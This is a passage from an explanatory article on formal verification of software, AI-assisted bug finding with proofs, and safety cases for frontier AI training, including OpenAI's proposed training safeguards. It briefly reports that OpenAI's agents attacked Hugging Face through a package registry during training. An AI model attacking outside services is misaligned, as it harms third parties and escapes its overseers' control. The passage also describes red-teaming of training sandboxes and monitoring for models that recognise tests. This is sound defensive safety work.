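RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists some of the bugs found. During decompression, a counter could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which fuzzers rarely reach because large inputs slow them down. The list also includes an out-of-range read that depended on the order of file operations, a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parsing library, and a logic error that let someone bypass a limit on loading files. Claude fixed the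 bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

Rocq checked the proofs, which are about machine instructions rather than source code, so a compiler can't introduce an error afterwards. A fuzz test that people have been running for years also makes a better specification than one written from scratch, because the maintainers would probably have noticed if the test were trivial or called the wrong function.

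The specification is still narrow, since a decompressor that ignored its input and stopped immediately would satisfy it. RBC-Ukraine reports Anthropic's warning that verified software can still contain errors, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or phones use. A phone's processor runs different compiled code, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, although the corrections to the source code help everyone. Both companies would also benefit if people believed that AI had made verification cheap.

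### Looking for bugs by attempting a proof

A later Anthropic experiment compared proof attempts with other ways of finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, with the corrections removed. A logic bug makes a program break one of its own rules, often without crashing. For example, a database might return the wrong rows.

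The model tried four methods. In code review, it read the code and tested its suspicions. In informal proof, it tried to argue that the code always follows the rule. It also directed a fuzzer and a symbolic execution engine, which works out what a program does with unknown values and solves for inputs that lead to a particular result. The researchers ran the model's inputs on the old and corrected versions of the program and counted a claimed bug as found only if the results differed.

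When the model had to work out the rule, code review found 11 of the 21 bugs, informal proof found 8, and symbolic execution and fuzzing found none. When the researchers told it the rule, informal proof found all 21 and code review found 20. The model noticed 13 bugs while reading the code for symbolic execution, but symbolic execution confirmed only 2 of them. Fuzzing found 1, probably because it mainly detects crashes.

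The failed proofs were useful because the point where an argument breaks down is a good place to look for a bug, and running the program then showed whether the bug was real. But the model had to know what the program was supposed to do. Giving it the correct rule raised the result for informal proof from 8 to 21, a much larger difference than that between informal proof and code review. This agrees with Dickson's view that defining the goal is harder than proving that a program meets it, although the researchers could supply the correct rule only because they already knew the bugs.

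Some models may have memorized the bugs during training. Without seeing any code, recent models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later. Memorization could have raised the scores when the model had to find the rule itself, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model did so much better with some methods than with others.

### Safety cases

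Nobody has a proof that a large language model will behave well during training, so its developers have to combine weaker kinds of evidence. Other industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each.

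For example, a developer might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. The argument could combine a proof that the firewall's rules block every outside address, an inspection showing that all network cables lead through the firewall, and the results of a team that tried to reach the internet from inside the network. If the team succeeds, having separate parts makes it easier to find the mistake. If the firewall let a forbidden packet through, there may be a mistake in the proof or the firewall's software. If the packet took another route, the inspectors missed that route.

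On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

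The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, but only for reinforcement learning, not for the later use of a model inside or outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of the newest models to attack the environments that will contain them, so that developers can close the gaps they find. Developers should also attack every service that a model could reach during training, including a package registry like the one in July. They should watch for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically, and records of agents' actions should be stored where nobody can alter them.

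These measures are tests, monitors and records, not proofs. This is reasonable, since developers can't yet formally define good behavior for a model. But some components, such as the software that isolates the model or stores records, are ordinary programs with clear specifications, and developers could verify them as they have verified compilers. A safety case would then show which of its claims rest on proofs and which on tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases as a process by November.

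### Choosing a test for each kind of failure

Testers who know how proofs fail can direct their attacks at the weakest points.

| How the proof fails | Test most likely to expose it | What that test can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is wrong | Take a system that is known to be unsafe and check whether it satisfies the definition, as researchers did with versions of Wi-Fi vulnerable to KRACK | Harms that nobody has thought of, because there is no unsafe example to try |
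| The model leaves out part of the system | Attack the deployed system, including its timing, error messages and hardware, or run a privacy audit on the actual training code | Channels that the testers don't measure, and inputs or records they don't try |
| An assumption is false | Publish it as a puzzle or in a competition, and give rivals years to attack it | Attacks that depend on ideas nobody has applied yet, as with SIKE, and assumptions about people or AI systems that no referee can check |
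| The reasoning or the checking program contains an error | Run the proof through several up-to-date independent checkers, and ask people and AI models to search for a proof of False | Faults that all the checkers share, and correct proofs of the wrong statement |
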